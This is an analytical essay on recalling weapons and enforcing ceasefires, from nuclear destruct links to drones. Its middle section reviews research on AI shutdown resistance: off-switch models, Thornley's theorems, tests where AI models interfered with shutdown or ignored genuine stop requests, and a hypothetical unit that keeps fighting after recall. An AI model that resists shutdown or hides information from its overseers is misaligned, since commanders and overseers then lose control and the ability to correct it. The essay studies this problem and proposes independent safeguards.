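A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires each country to make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage" if one of its nuclear weapons is involved in an accident that could start a nuclear war. Frankel pointed out in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) that neither government could do this once a missile was in the air. He searched archives and asked former officials, but found no American study of the problem. The agreement doesn't explicitly require either country to build a destruct system in advance, though its chief American negotiator read it as a duty to make every feasible effort.

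Frankel, a physicist, proposed a five-step system. In the first three steps, sensors at the silos and infrared satellites would detect every launch, including launches by the missile's own side, the information would go to a control centre, and someone there with the authority to order a launch would decide whether each one was legitimate. At lower levels, different people would handle launching missiles and destroying them. If the power to launch passed to a general, the power to destroy would pass to him too.

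Fourth, the centre would send a code through a satellite to a receiver on the part of the missile that carries the warhead. Frankel calculated that the satellite's transmitter would need at most 12 watts, about as much as a bright LED bulb. Finally, the launching country would give the missile's launch time, position and path to the threatened country, which could then watch the missile being destroyed.

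Disarming the warhead by radio would be simplest, but the threatened country couldn't tell that this had happened and might retaliate anyway. Even a conventional explosion might be a trick that left the warhead intact. Frankel considered a very small nuclear explosion high above the earth, because satellites could detect its X-rays. A cruise missile could instead fly to an uninhabited place and climb to where radar could detect it.

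Each missile would have its own random code. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the missile's receiver shut off after 100 attempts, an enemy guessing codes would have about one chance in 43 million of destroying the missile. Frankel also wanted to divide the codes among several centres, so that a spy in one could not obtain them all.

He added a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct receiver. A president who had irrevocably decided to fight could send this code to the missiles so that a stolen destruct code would no longer work.

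### What encryption can and cannot answer

General Thomas Power, an early commander of Strategic Air Command, objected that an enemy could obtain the code, warning that a recall mechanism would let people who knew about it "dud" the weapon. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes him from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, reply that secure radio links have improved enormously. They want a one-way abort link in Sentinel, the programme to replace the roughly 400 Minuteman missiles, with codes loaded just before launch.

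Modern cryptography answers the technical part of Power's objection. Frankel's short code was already hard to guess, and a 128-digit code would be practically impossible to guess. But encryption offers much less protection against an officer who sells the codes or a chip altered in the factory. Allen and Levin acknowledge that their proposal assumes untampered electronics. Frankel accepted that no design could reduce the risk of espionage to zero, and quoted the former national security adviser McGeorge Bundy: "The President would want to be told that there is no risk."

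Frankel's second code was meant to give that assurance, but it cannot when a recall would be most useful. A president who launches on an uncertain warning has to leave the destruct receivers on so that he can change his mind. If the warning turns out to be true, an enemy with stolen codes can use them to destroy the missiles while the receivers are on.

Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked the added complexity and the risk of a malfunction. This objection is also technical, but I think it is weaker than the one about theft. If the new equipment wrongly destroyed one missile in 1,000, a salvo of 400 would lose fewer than one on average, while theft could affect all 400 at once.

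Other objections are strategic, so better codes would not remove them. A leader who could take back a launch might order one more readily. Frankel thought a destruct link would give leaders about 20 more minutes to check a warning and would make the threat to launch on warning more believable. He acknowledged that a president might also "play chicken" with missiles in flight, but thought this unlikely given the previous 40 years. That history is weak evidence, because no leader in those years could have called a missile back. The bombers are better evidence. The Air Force was willing to launch them automatically because they could return.

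Launching missiles would also be much more provocative than sending bombers to circle in the Arctic. The other side would see hundreds of missiles coming and have less than half an hour to respond. It might fire before the first side had decided whether to destroy its missiles in flight, and the destruct link would work only on the first side's missiles.

Deterrence might also weaken if an enemy believed it could disable the missiles. Even a false belief would be dangerous, and secrecy about the codes would make it hard to correct. The United States could largely avoid this problem by fitting the link only to land-based missiles, because an enemy with every code would still face the submarines that carry about half of the active US nuclear arsenal. A country that relied on one type of missile would take a much bigger risk.

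I favour fitting part of the force with a destruct link for unauthorized and accidental launches, along with a firm rule against launching missiles expecting to recall them. But nobody could enforce that rule on a president in a crisis.

### Orders for when the government is gone

Garwin (1997), in *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces*, suggested reversing the design for submarines, so that a missile would destroy itself after launch unless the national command had sent the submarine an authorization code. Because the code would go to the submarine, the missile would have no radio receiver for an enemy to attack. The design would stop a rogue crew, but not a launch the president had ordered by mistake. It also has the usual weakness of a fail-safe, because an enemy who destroyed the government before it sent the code would also disarm the submarines.

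British missile submarines can fire without a code from London, so they can act even if they lose contact with the government. Every new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines. It stays sealed in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only if an attack appears to have destroyed the government. One of the checks is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The letter may tell the commander to retaliate, hold back, use his own judgement or place himself under an ally's command.

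An enemy that kills the prime minister cannot count on escaping retaliation, because it doesn't know what is in the letters. But the letters need not lead to an attack, so failure or lost contact does not necessarily lead to the use of force, as it would in a purely fail-deadly system. A hidden submarine can also wait for days while its commander checks whether a broken radio is causing the silence.

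Soviet leaders worried more about losing command in a first strike, but they were unwilling to give generals advance authority to launch, something American presidents had done. So they built Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. As Brown and Lewis describe it, missiles in heavily protected silos would carry radio equipment instead of warheads and, once in flight, broadcast the launch order to any surviving nuclear missiles.

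Blair (2014) writes that Perimeter, the "dead hand", automated retaliation, whereas Brown and Lewis call it semi-automatic. The second description better fits most accounts, in which leaders would switch the system on in a crisis and a small crew in a bunker would make the final decision. A crew that had lost contact would still be deciding with very little information. But leaders who trusted Perimeter had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, since retaliation would follow even if they waited and died.

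| Arrangement | If no message arrives | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers under positive control | They do not attack | A jammed radio prevents a real attack |
| Missile with Frankel's link | It continues to its target | A mistaken or unauthorized strike goes ahead |
| Submarine missile with Garwin's device | It destroys itself if fired | Killing the leaders prevents retaliation |
| British submarine | The commander eventually opens the letter | He misreads the silence |
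| Perimeter, once switched on | The crew may order a launch | They retaliate for an attack that never happened |

### Weapons used every day

Suppose a country would need to stop a missile in flight once a century, and an enemy has a 1 per cent chance each year of being able to misuse the destruct link. If the link otherwise works, it does more good than harm only if a hostile stop would be less harmful than one missed stop. The two harms are close for a country whose survival may depend on its missiles. The case against recall is much weaker for drones, because armies use them every day and so would need to stop them more often.

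Now suppose a force flies 1,000 drone attacks a day and needs to abort one in 1,000 after launch, or 365 a year. With the same 1 per cent risk of misuse, the link is worth having unless a hostile stop would do more than 36,500 times as much harm as one missed abort. A false stop of a single drone usually does little harm, and its owner can send another.

This supports aborting drones one at a time more strongly than it supports a stand-down order for the whole force. An enemy who grounded every drone on the first morning of an invasion might do as much damage as one who disabled a country's missiles. Codes are also easier to capture from drones than from missiles in guarded silos. But operators who abort drone attacks every week will discover when the link is unreliable, while a missile's destruct link might go 50 years before its first real use.

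Positive control may be the most useful lesson drone commanders can take from nuclear forces. Drones could fly to a line short of the enemy's jamming and turn back there unless a human ordered them on. A commander who expects to be able to abort may launch on thin evidence, as the Air Force was prepared to do with its bombers, so it matters that the drones turn back if they receive no order.

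## Whether a force run by AI would obey a stop order

Positive control relied on bomber crews turning back when they received no order. A drone with simple software would also turn back, because its program allows nothing else. Software that plans its own actions may disobey a stop order. It receives a goal, such as destroying the vehicles in a valley, and works out how to achieve it. It will usually destroy fewer vehicles if somebody switches it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A plan that keeps the switch from working can therefore score higher than one that leaves it alone, even if nobody programmed the software to protect itself.

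In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses tests from 2025 and 2026 in which some AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down. He thinks the tests are weak evidence of a general danger, partly because clearer instructions removed the behaviour in three leading models. Theorists have tried to work out when a planning machine would have reason to leave its off switch alone.

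### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine that is considering an action. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or tell a human its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. Its goal is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know exactly what the action is worth to her.

Suppose the machine is considering an attack on vehicles that are enemy tanks with probability 0.6 and ambulances with probability 0.4. Attacking tanks is worth +10 and attacking ambulances is worth −10. Acting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows what the vehicles are, she allows the attack only on tanks, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, because she uses it only to prevent attacks that also have negative value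 under the machine's own objective.

This advantage shrinks if the human makes mistakes or the machine has more confidence that the attack is good. If that confidence is *p* and the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, whatever the vehicles are, then waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1). The advantage of waiting is therefore 10(1 − *p* − *e*).

| Machine's confidence | Human never errs | Human errs 5% of the time | Human errs 20% of the time |
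|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 99% | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 |

A machine has reason to defer to a human only if it estimates that the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 99 per cent confident that it is right, it will calculate that it does better to bypass a human who errs one time in twenty, even if that confidence is unjustified.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume more realistically that people err mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

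Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

E[*π*′] measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its true value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. Uncertainty makes waiting worthwhile only if her decisions follow the true value. If she presses the switch at random, the first term is zero and the machine can only lose by waiting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human is imperfect, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

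A machine made uncertain about everything would choose badly among its options, so designers can't solve the problem that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss in performance grows with the number of actions available, which makes the approach look unpromising for software that directs hundreds of weapons.

### When asking is slow or the human knows less

The game assumes that the machine loses nothing by asking. If the tanks may drive away while the commander decides, waiting becomes less valuable, and once the chance of their escaping exceeds two-thirds, it is worth less than the 2 points from attacking immediately. The game also assumes that the machine can learn about the vehicles only from the commander. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if it had another way to learn about them, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

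Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that a machine might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn what people want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a finding by Milli and colleagues that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can outperform one that follows their literal instructions. That is an advantage in a household assistant, but a general who has just signed a truce needs the force to follow the stop order as given.

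In battle, the machine and the commander usually know different things. A drone's camera may show that a vehicle is a tank, while only the commander knows about a truce. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a machine may then have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human. In the paper's example, an assistant can see whether a file-deleting program is old or new, but only the user knows which version of the operating system she has. The assistant scores 1 point on average if it always asks her, and 1.75 if it runs old programs without asking and asks only about new ones, because an old program does little harm on the wrong system.

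Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can defer less to a human when the human has more information, when the machine has less, or when the two can exchange short messages. An army therefore can't assume that a better video link will make its planning software more likely to obey a stop order.

### Machines that learn from interruptions

A machine can also learn to avoid interruptions without understanding what a switch is. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down outside and carries it in. Trips outside therefore earn only 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner wanted the boxes from outside. If a drone's training flights often end early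 while it is within radio range, it might similarly learn to fly out of range.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes interrupting a machine's actions without letting the interruptions affect what it learns. A system is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. Q-learning, a common method of learning by trial and error, already has this property because it judges each action by the best next action available. A related method called Sarsa lacks the property because it judges each action by the next action the machine actually takes, even if an interruption forces it, but a small change to the method fixes this.

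The proof for Q-learning requires a finite set of situations, each reachable from every other, and unlimited opportunities to try every action. While the machine is learning, a stop order must also fail some of the time, though less and less often, so that interruptions don't prevent the machine from exploring. An army could accept an unreliable stop order in a simulator, but not when its weapons are operating over a town. It could finish the training first and then add a stop that always works, but a force that keeps learning in the field, as the Autonomous Warfare Command's might, would still need stop orders to fail sometimes for the proof to apply.

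Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every learning method can be made safe in this way. They also say that interruptions announced in advance, as a truce might be, may need a completely different solution. Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, find that when an adversary is present, designers must trade off the machine's chance of learning the best behaviour against its chance of escaping a dangerous situation the adversary has created.

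### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers machines that can influence whether somebody presses their shutdown button. He uses "preference" to mean only that a machine reliably chooses actions leading to some outcomes over others. His first theorem is that a machine that prefers to keep running will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button, and one that prefers to stop will try to get it pressed. If a machine in an armed force got its own button pressed, the result would be a false stop with no enemy involved.

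The theorem has six conditions. The machine's preference between two options must not depend on what other options are available, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. It must think at least one step ahead and prefer higher chances of better outcomes. It must be indifferent to shifts in probability between outcomes it ranks equally. It must also be indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so.

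Thornley's second theorem suggests that few useful machines could be indifferent to the button and so escape the first theorem's conclusion. It keeps the two conditions about consistency and independence from other options, and adds that, given any two outcomes, the machine either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose a drone can destroy zero to five tanks on either a short mission or a long one, and always prefers destroying more tanks on a mission of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short-mission outcome with a long-mission outcome, and the drone can be indifferent in at most six. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence when the mission ends.

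The third theorem also assumes that only the machine's score at each moment and the time of shutdown matter. Under that assumption, the more patient a machine is, meaning willing to wait for a larger reward, the more it will sacrifice now to control the shutdown button later. In Thornley's example, a machine that discovers facts gives up 50 facts now to avoid a shutdown and discover 101 afterwards. Commanders would want patient planning software for a long campaign, and that patience would make the problem worse.

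Designers have to break at least one of the conditions, and Thornley finds none they could break that would clearly keep the machine both useful and easy to stop. They could train it to dislike tampering with the button, but nobody could yet be confident that the dislike would extend to ways of tampering the trainers hadn't thought of, or that it would outweigh an unusually large reward.

Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes what a machine prefers before anyone asks it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that something is wrong, so a machine that cares about human wishes should change its plan. This is a good objection to the claim that machines would ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe, which is Thorstad's main target, but it is less reassuring for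 a truce. If the machine's goal mentions only tanks and its targets are clearly tanks, the order gives it no reason to think the attack is a mistake.

A later proposal, building on Thornley's work, is to train machines to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. As Thorstad describes it, Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this in small grid-based games where a machine collects coins and can press a button to extend the game. The machines collected nearly as many coins as possible for whatever length they played, but chose the length more or less at random. Thorstad points out that they therefore missed coins they could have collected by playing longer. A drone trained this way might be as likely to end its mission early as to recharge and continue. An army might tolerate this in attack drones, but probably not in a battery defending a city.

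### Doubting a real order

An armed force also has to train its machines to reject forged orders, and a machine that learns this too well may doubt real ones. Suppose a real stop order comes once in 1,000 days and a forged one once in 100 days, and the machine's check accepts every real order. If the check also passes a share *q* of forgeries, the chance that an accepted order is real is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01*q*)

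If forged stop orders outnumber real ones ten to one, and a check accepts every real order but also 1 per cent of forgeries, an accepted order is 91 per cent likely to be real. If the check accepts 20 per cent of forgeries, that likelihood falls to 33 per cent. A machine that weighed the harms as a commander might would then obey only if ignoring a real order were more than twice as harmful as obeying a forged one.

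An enemy who wants the fighting to continue can lower these figures by sending more forgeries. At one forgery a day, an order that passes even the better check is only 9 per cent likely to be real. Training can make matters worse. At the original rates there are ten forgeries for every real order, so a machine that ignored every order would be right ten times out of eleven. Its trainers would have to penalise ignoring a real order much more heavily than obeying a forged one, or show it many more real orders than it would receive in service.

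*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in AI models working on software tasks. When the models could not check who had sent a request, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to obey only 4 per cent of genuine stop requests on one set of tasks, but it also obeyed 26 of 32 forged ones. Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none of the forgeries but failed to obey 47.5 per cent of the genuine requests. The sample of forgeries is small. The trade-off is also not inevitable, since DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well on both measures.

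Giving the models a way to verify signatures cut Qwen's failures on genuine requests to 11.7 per cent and Gemini's to 1.1 per cent. Many of the remaining failures on those tasks included a response calling the request suspicious, mostly from Qwen, which seldom used the check. In replays of real programmers' sessions, the models failed to obey only 1.4 per cent of requests, but about 61 per cent of those failures came after the check had confirmed the request.

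Good cryptographic authentication should accept far fewer than 1 per cent of forged stop orders, so the main reason to doubt an authenticated order is that the key may have been stolen. But authentication helps only if the planning software is bound by the result. An army should decide in advance how much evidence a stop order needs and build that threshold into a separate check, so that the planning software cannot reassess the order. The drawback is that the machines will also obey a stop order sent with a stolen key.

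### Today's weapons run narrower software

Most of this theory concerns machines unlike the weapons now in use. Thornley gives MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, as an example of a system that is easy to shut down. It doesn't represent the possibility of being shut down and has no means of preventing it. The same is presumably true of software that recognises a propane tank or follows a truck. Software did not disobey orders at Zaporizhzhia or in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns.

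Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagine commanders recalling an autonomous unit that has orders to "defend at all costs". The unit treats the recall as contrary to its goal and keeps fighting. The paper offers no evidence that a fielded weapon has done this, and none seems to be public. For now, a stop order is much more likely to fail because of a broken radio than because a weapon overrides it.

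This could change first in the software that plans for a whole force. Language models such as Claude, which the Pentagon has already used, resemble the machines in Thornley's theorems much more than a drone's camera software does. The warehouse robot's bias does not require understanding switches, so it could also affect simple weapons that learn by trial and error.

### Stops that bypass the planning software

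If nobody can be sure that planning software will carry out a stop order, an army needs a way to stop its weapons that does not depend on that software. Perez calls for safeguards in case an ordinary stop fails, including fallbacks that do not rely on AI. In a drone, the fallback could be a small, separate circuit between the planning software and the warhead. The circuit would disconnect the warhead's trigger when a valid stop order arrives or the drone's permission expires, whatever the software commands. An Aegis ship's fire-inhibit switch blocks its launchers in a similar way.

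Every weapon needs its own stop circuit, because several computers may be running copies of the planning software, and stopping one copy would leave the others giving orders. The circuit needs its own receiver, clock, battery and means of checking orders, and the planning software must have no way to change any of them. Fuel and ammunition also impose limits that software can't override, especially if people have to supply them by hand.

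Disconnecting the trigger ends the attacks but doesn't bring the drone down safely. A separate autopilot that can only fly to a safe place and land could do that, but it would add weight. The circuit also needs a default behaviour for when the link is lost.

An independent circuit is useful only if the commander knows when to use it. If she sees the battle only through reports from the planning software, she may not learn that the software is attacking the wrong targets. Garber and colleagues cite earlier work showing that AI assistants can have an incentive to tamper with what people observe. She therefore needs some information that doesn't pass through that software.

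Suppose the planning software ignores one stop order in 100, and the separate circuit fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures were independent, a weapon would keep attacking after only one order in 100,000. But software that ignores orders may also have found a way around the circuit, so the two could fail together. To test for this after each major update, engineers could load a version of the planning software that tries to continue every attack after a stop order, and check on a test range whether the weapons still stop.

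## Carrying out a ceasefire between automated forces

In a ceasefire, each side has to stop its own force and believe that the other side is stopping too, although it cannot control the enemy's machines. Human armies have used delays, maps and clocks to deal with this problem for centuries.

### How armistices reached the troops

The basic law is still in the Hague Regulations of 1907. Under article 36, an armistice suspends military operations by mutual agreement, and if it has no set length, either side may resume fighting after giving the agreed warning. Article 37 allows an armistice to cover the whole war or only certain forces in a fixed area. Article 38 requires the parties to notify the authorities and the troops officially and in good time, and fighting stops immediately afterwards or on an agreed date. Article 39 leaves dealings with local civilians to the terms of the armistice.

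The last two articles cover violations. Under article 40, a serious violation by one side lets the other denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, resume fighting at once. Under article 41, if private individuals break the armistice on their own initiative, the injured side may only demand their punishment and compensation for its losses. An attack by a drone whose software misclassified a tractor as a tank fits neither article well, because no government ordered the attack and the drone isn't a private individual. Governments with automated forces should settle in the truce how they will treat such an error.

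When messages travelled slowly, the hardest part of a ceasefire was telling the forces about it. The Treaty of Ghent, which Britain and the United States signed in December 1814, required both governments, immediately after ratification, to order their forces to stop fighting. Because the news would take weeks or months to reach ships at sea, each side also had to return any ship it captured more than a set number of days after ratification. The limit was 12 days off most of the North American coast, 30 days in the rest of the North Atlantic and up to 120 days in the most distant waters. These limits could not prevent late attacks, but they settled in advance who would bear the loss.

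Even 120 days was too short for confirmed news of the peace to reach one American captain. On 30 June 1815, more than four months after ratification, his sloop, the *Peacock*, met a small British warship, the *Nautilus*, in the Sunda Strait, between Java and Sumatra. The British told him the war was over. He suspected a trick, ordered them to lower their flag and opened fire when they refused, killing several people. He could not authenticate the news, and the British had an obvious reason to lie.

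Delegates signed the armistice with Germany shortly after 5 a.m. on 11 November 1918, and fighting on land was to stop at 11 a.m. The delay gave headquarters time to reach the trenches by telephone and runner. The historian Joseph Persico estimated that about 2,700 men died that day, some of them before the signing. Many American commanders had no instructions for the hours before 11 a.m., and some kept attacking ground they could have crossed safely that afternoon.

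Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered Germany's submarines to stop attacking on 4 May 1945. The next afternoon one of them, U-853, sank an American coal ship off Rhode Island, killing 12 men. American warships then destroyed the submarine with its whole crew. A submerged submarine could not receive ordinary radio signals, so U-853's crew may never have heard the order.

The Korean armistice of 27 July 1953 set both a time for the fighting to end and a line from which the armies had to withdraw. Delegates signed at 10 a.m., the fighting was to end at 10 p.m., and both sides kept shelling each other during the day. Each army then had 72 hours to withdraw two kilometres from the line. Keeping the armies four kilometres apart after the fighting stopped gave nervous sentries fewer chances to restart it.

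### The coordinated attack problem

Having the two forces' computers agree on a halt between themselves might avoid these delays, but it can't be completely reliable if messages can be lost. Computer scientists have shown why with the coordinated attack problem. In the usual story, two generals on opposite hills must attack a valley together or lose, and the enemy may capture any messenger they send.

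Two forces need to halt together, because a force that stops alone may be destroyed. Suppose one force offers to stop and the other replies "agreed". The second force cannot confirm that its reply arrived, so it needs an acknowledgement before it stops. The first force then cannot confirm that its acknowledgement arrived, and each further message leaves its sender with the same uncertainty.

A short proof shows that no cleverer exchange of messages would help. Suppose some scheme guarantees that either both forces stop or neither does, whichever messages are lost, and that neither stops if no message arrives. Of the cases in which both stop, consider the one in which the fewest messages arrive. The sender of the last message to arrive can't tell whether it got through, so the sender would still stop if that message and any sent after it had been lost. The scheme guarantees that the other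 force would then stop too. Both forces would therefore stop with one fewer message arriving, which contradicts the choice of the case with the fewest, so no such scheme can exist.

The proof rules out certainty, but sending a message many times can still give high confidence. Repetition helps much less when an enemy is jamming the link.

Fixing the time in advance avoids much of the problem because the two sides no longer have to reach agreement over an unreliable link. Delegates who watch each other sign know that both sides know the hour, and a machine that has received the order needs only a clock to follow it. The delay also lets each side repeat the order to its own force. If each transmission reaches nine in ten of 10,000 machines, one attempt leaves about 1,000 uninformed, but six independent attempts would almost certainly reach them all. However, a machine with a broken antenna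 misses every attempt. If 1 per cent of the machines have one, 100 will keep fighting unless their permission to use force expires at the same hour.

A fixed hour also gives both sides a reason to fight until the last minute. A commander with 2,000 cheap drones and six hours left may decide to use them while he still can. The truce could reduce this danger by banning new offensives from the moment it is signed, but neither the ban nor the agreed hour can assure either side that the other will keep its word.

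### How a false alarm can restart a war

A truce normally leaves both sides free to defend themselves, and for automated forces this may be its weakest point. Suppose the two sides together have 10,000 machines that may fire in self-defence, and each wrongly detects an attack once in 100,000 hours of operation. A single machine would go more than 11 years between false alarms on average, but the two forces together would have one every ten hours. The chance of getting through the first day without a false alarm is about 9 per cent, and about 34 would be expected over a two-week truce.

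The outcome of a false alarm depends on how the other side's machines respond. Let *r* be the average number of return attacks that each attack provokes. If *r* is below 1, the exchange dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *r*) attacks, which is two when *r* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the exchange may keep growing. When *r* is 1.2 and the number of replies varies randomly (following a Poisson distribution), about 31 per cent of false alarms will set off fighting that doesn't end by itself. With one false alarm every ten hours, the truce would last about 32 hours on average. No machine would have broken its rules, since each either detected an attack or answered one.

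| Remedy | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Machines wait before returning fire | A sensor error may correct itself, or headquarters may intervene | A real attacker gets a head start |
| Both sides withdraw | Machines have fewer enemy targets to misread and more time to check them | Someone gives up ground, and long-range drones can still cross the gap |
| A human approves return fire | The human can consider whether one shot really means an attack | A mass attack may overwhelm the human, and a lost link prevents any approval |
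| The two commands have a direct line | The side at fault can admit an error before the other replies | A cheat can describe every attack as an error |

Withdrawal distances have to grow with the speed and range of the weapons. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses Korea's four-kilometre-wide demilitarized zone in under two and a half minutes. To give a commander five minutes to respond, the zone would have to be more than eight kilometres wide. The Minsk agreement of February 2015, between Ukraine and Russian-backed forces, required gaps of 50 to 140 kilometres between heavy weapons, depending on their type, but neither side fully complied. Drones that can fly 1,000 kilometres could cross any practical gap.

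Human approval is most useful for attacks across the line. If people reject half of the return attacks that machines propose, an *r* of 1.2 falls to 0.6 and the average exchange ends after two or three attacks. Machines could still shoot down incoming drones and missiles automatically, because destroying an unmanned weapon over one's own territory kills no crew and gives the other side little to avenge. Crewed aircraft should stay well away from these defences during a truce, because a battery may misidentify one as a missile.

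A direct line between the two sides works better if they have agreed how many errors to expect. If they expect 34 false alarms in two weeks, the probability of more than 50 occurring by chance is only about 0.3%, so a count above 50 would be good evidence of deliberate attacks or a serious new fault. A dishonest government could hide a few attacks below that limit, though probably not an offensive, but a truce that treated every shot as a serious violation would probably fail on its first day.

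### Checking that the other side has stopped

A force that has stopped fighting and one that is restocking can look the same for days. Suppose a commander thinks it equally likely that the enemy has accepted peace or is restocking, and that a restocking enemy would attack at a random time within ten days. Five quiet days would lower the chance that the enemy is restocking only from one-half to one-third. Quiet becomes strong evidence of peace only when it has lasted longer than restocking would take, and the enemy knows how long that is better than the commander does.

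Negotiators have therefore looked for signs that take effort to fake or reverse. In May 1945 the Allies ordered German submarines to surface, report their positions in plain language and fly a black or blue flag. Surfaced submarines were easy to see and sink. To prevent rearmament, the Korean armistice allowed each side to replace worn-out weapons only one for one, through ports where neutral inspectors could check them. The arrangement worked badly, and the American-led command renounced it in 1957.

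Counting replacements would be harder with drones, which people can assemble in a basement from commercial parts. Measuring how long a force needs to start fighting again would be more practical. Drones that are holding fire can resume within seconds. If their owner parks them in the open and stores the warheads 100 kilometres away, resuming takes several hours, and satellites or observers might notice the trucks bringing the warheads back. But a slow restart is dangerous for a country that expects a surprise attack, so both sides would have to accept similar delays.

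Software is much harder to check. A machine could keep a signed log of every change in its permission to fire, but its owner controls the program that writes the log. Foreign inspectors with full access could confirm what the program does, but they might also learn how to forge orders to the machine, so neither government would willingly give the other's inspectors that access.

### Weapons already laid or in flight

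The truce must also say whether a missile launched before the deadline that lands after it is a violation. If nothing may land after midnight, the last permissible launch time depends on the weapon, much as the Treaty of Ghent set different dates for different seas.

| Weapon | Assumed flight | Last launch for a midnight truce |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range one-way drone | 1,000 km at 180 km/h | About 6:25 p.m. |
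| Cruise missile | 1,000 km at 880 km/h | About 10:50 p.m. |
| Loitering munition | 40 minutes of searching | 11:20 p.m. |
| Ballistic missile from Iran to Israel | About 12 minutes | 11:48 p.m. |

A force that can recall its drones could launch them closer to the start of a ceasefire, though the enemy can't easily tell which drones will turn back. If recall is impossible, the two sides could exchange lists of weapons still in the air, so that neither mistakes a weapon launched before the ceasefire for a new attack. The lists would also help each side shoot down the other's remaining weapons, which a government that really wants the truce should welcome.

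The parties to a ceasefire need to map any weapons they have left lying in wait. The 1918 armistice gave Germany 48 hours to reveal mines and delayed-action fuses in the territory it was leaving, and the Korean armistice required both sides to report and clear minefields in the strip between them. The same duty should apply to drones parked beside a road with their cameras on. Mines that disarm themselves reduce the number to report, but civilians still need to know where the rest are.

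### India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 and used drones against each other on a larger scale than ever before. At 3:35 p.m. Indian time on 10 May, Pakistan's director general of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop at 5 p.m., which left 85 minutes to inform their large armed forces. People in Srinagar and Jammu heard explosions that evening, Indian officials reported Pakistani drones, and each government accused the other of violations. By morning the border was mostly quiet, and two days later the two officers spoke again and agreed to consider reducing troops.

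A direct line between the two sides and a fixed hour for the ceasefire both helped, although American pressure may have mattered as much. Violations in the first hours didn't provoke a general response, because people on both sides could wait to see whether the drones kept coming. They couldn't have waited if their machines had been programmed to return fire immediately.

The truce between Israel and Iran in June 2025 came closer to failing. President Trump announced that Iran would stop first and Israel 12 hours later, which left many people unsure when the truce began. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 24, 2025, Morning Edition* (2025) counts the ceasefire from midnight, Washington time. It records five Iranian missile attacks shortly before midnight and two after it, at 12:06 and about 3:25 a.m. An order that arrived a few minutes late could explain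 the 12:06 attack, but is unlikely to explain the one more than three hours later. Iran denied firing after the deadline.

Israel sent aircraft to retaliate. Trump publicly demanded that the pilots turn back, and after he spoke to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel attacked a single radar site and called off the other strikes. The truce survived because the response took hours and the aircraft could be recalled. If Israel had used an automated system to retaliate for the first late missile, the attacks would have been over before anyone could call to stop them.

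### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader and several senior commanders in the opening strikes. When an interviewer pressed Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi about attacks on Iran's Gulf neighbours, he said that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions given in advance, according to Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026). The human units he described resemble a drone that by default keeps attacking after it loses its communications link.

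President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran's forces had orders to stop attacking the Gulf states, but dozens of attacks followed, according to The National's *Iran's president says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks* (2026). The order may not have reached the units, or commanders may have ignored a president who lacked the power to enforce it. *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026), from the Middle East Forum, an advocacy group hostile to Iran's government, rejects the excuse that the units were disorganised. It argues that such units could not have fired the 137 missiles and 209 drones reportedly launched at the United Arab Emirates on the first day of the war. The size of the salvo is good evidence of planning before the war, but units that followed a plan together on the first day could still have been out of reach a week later.

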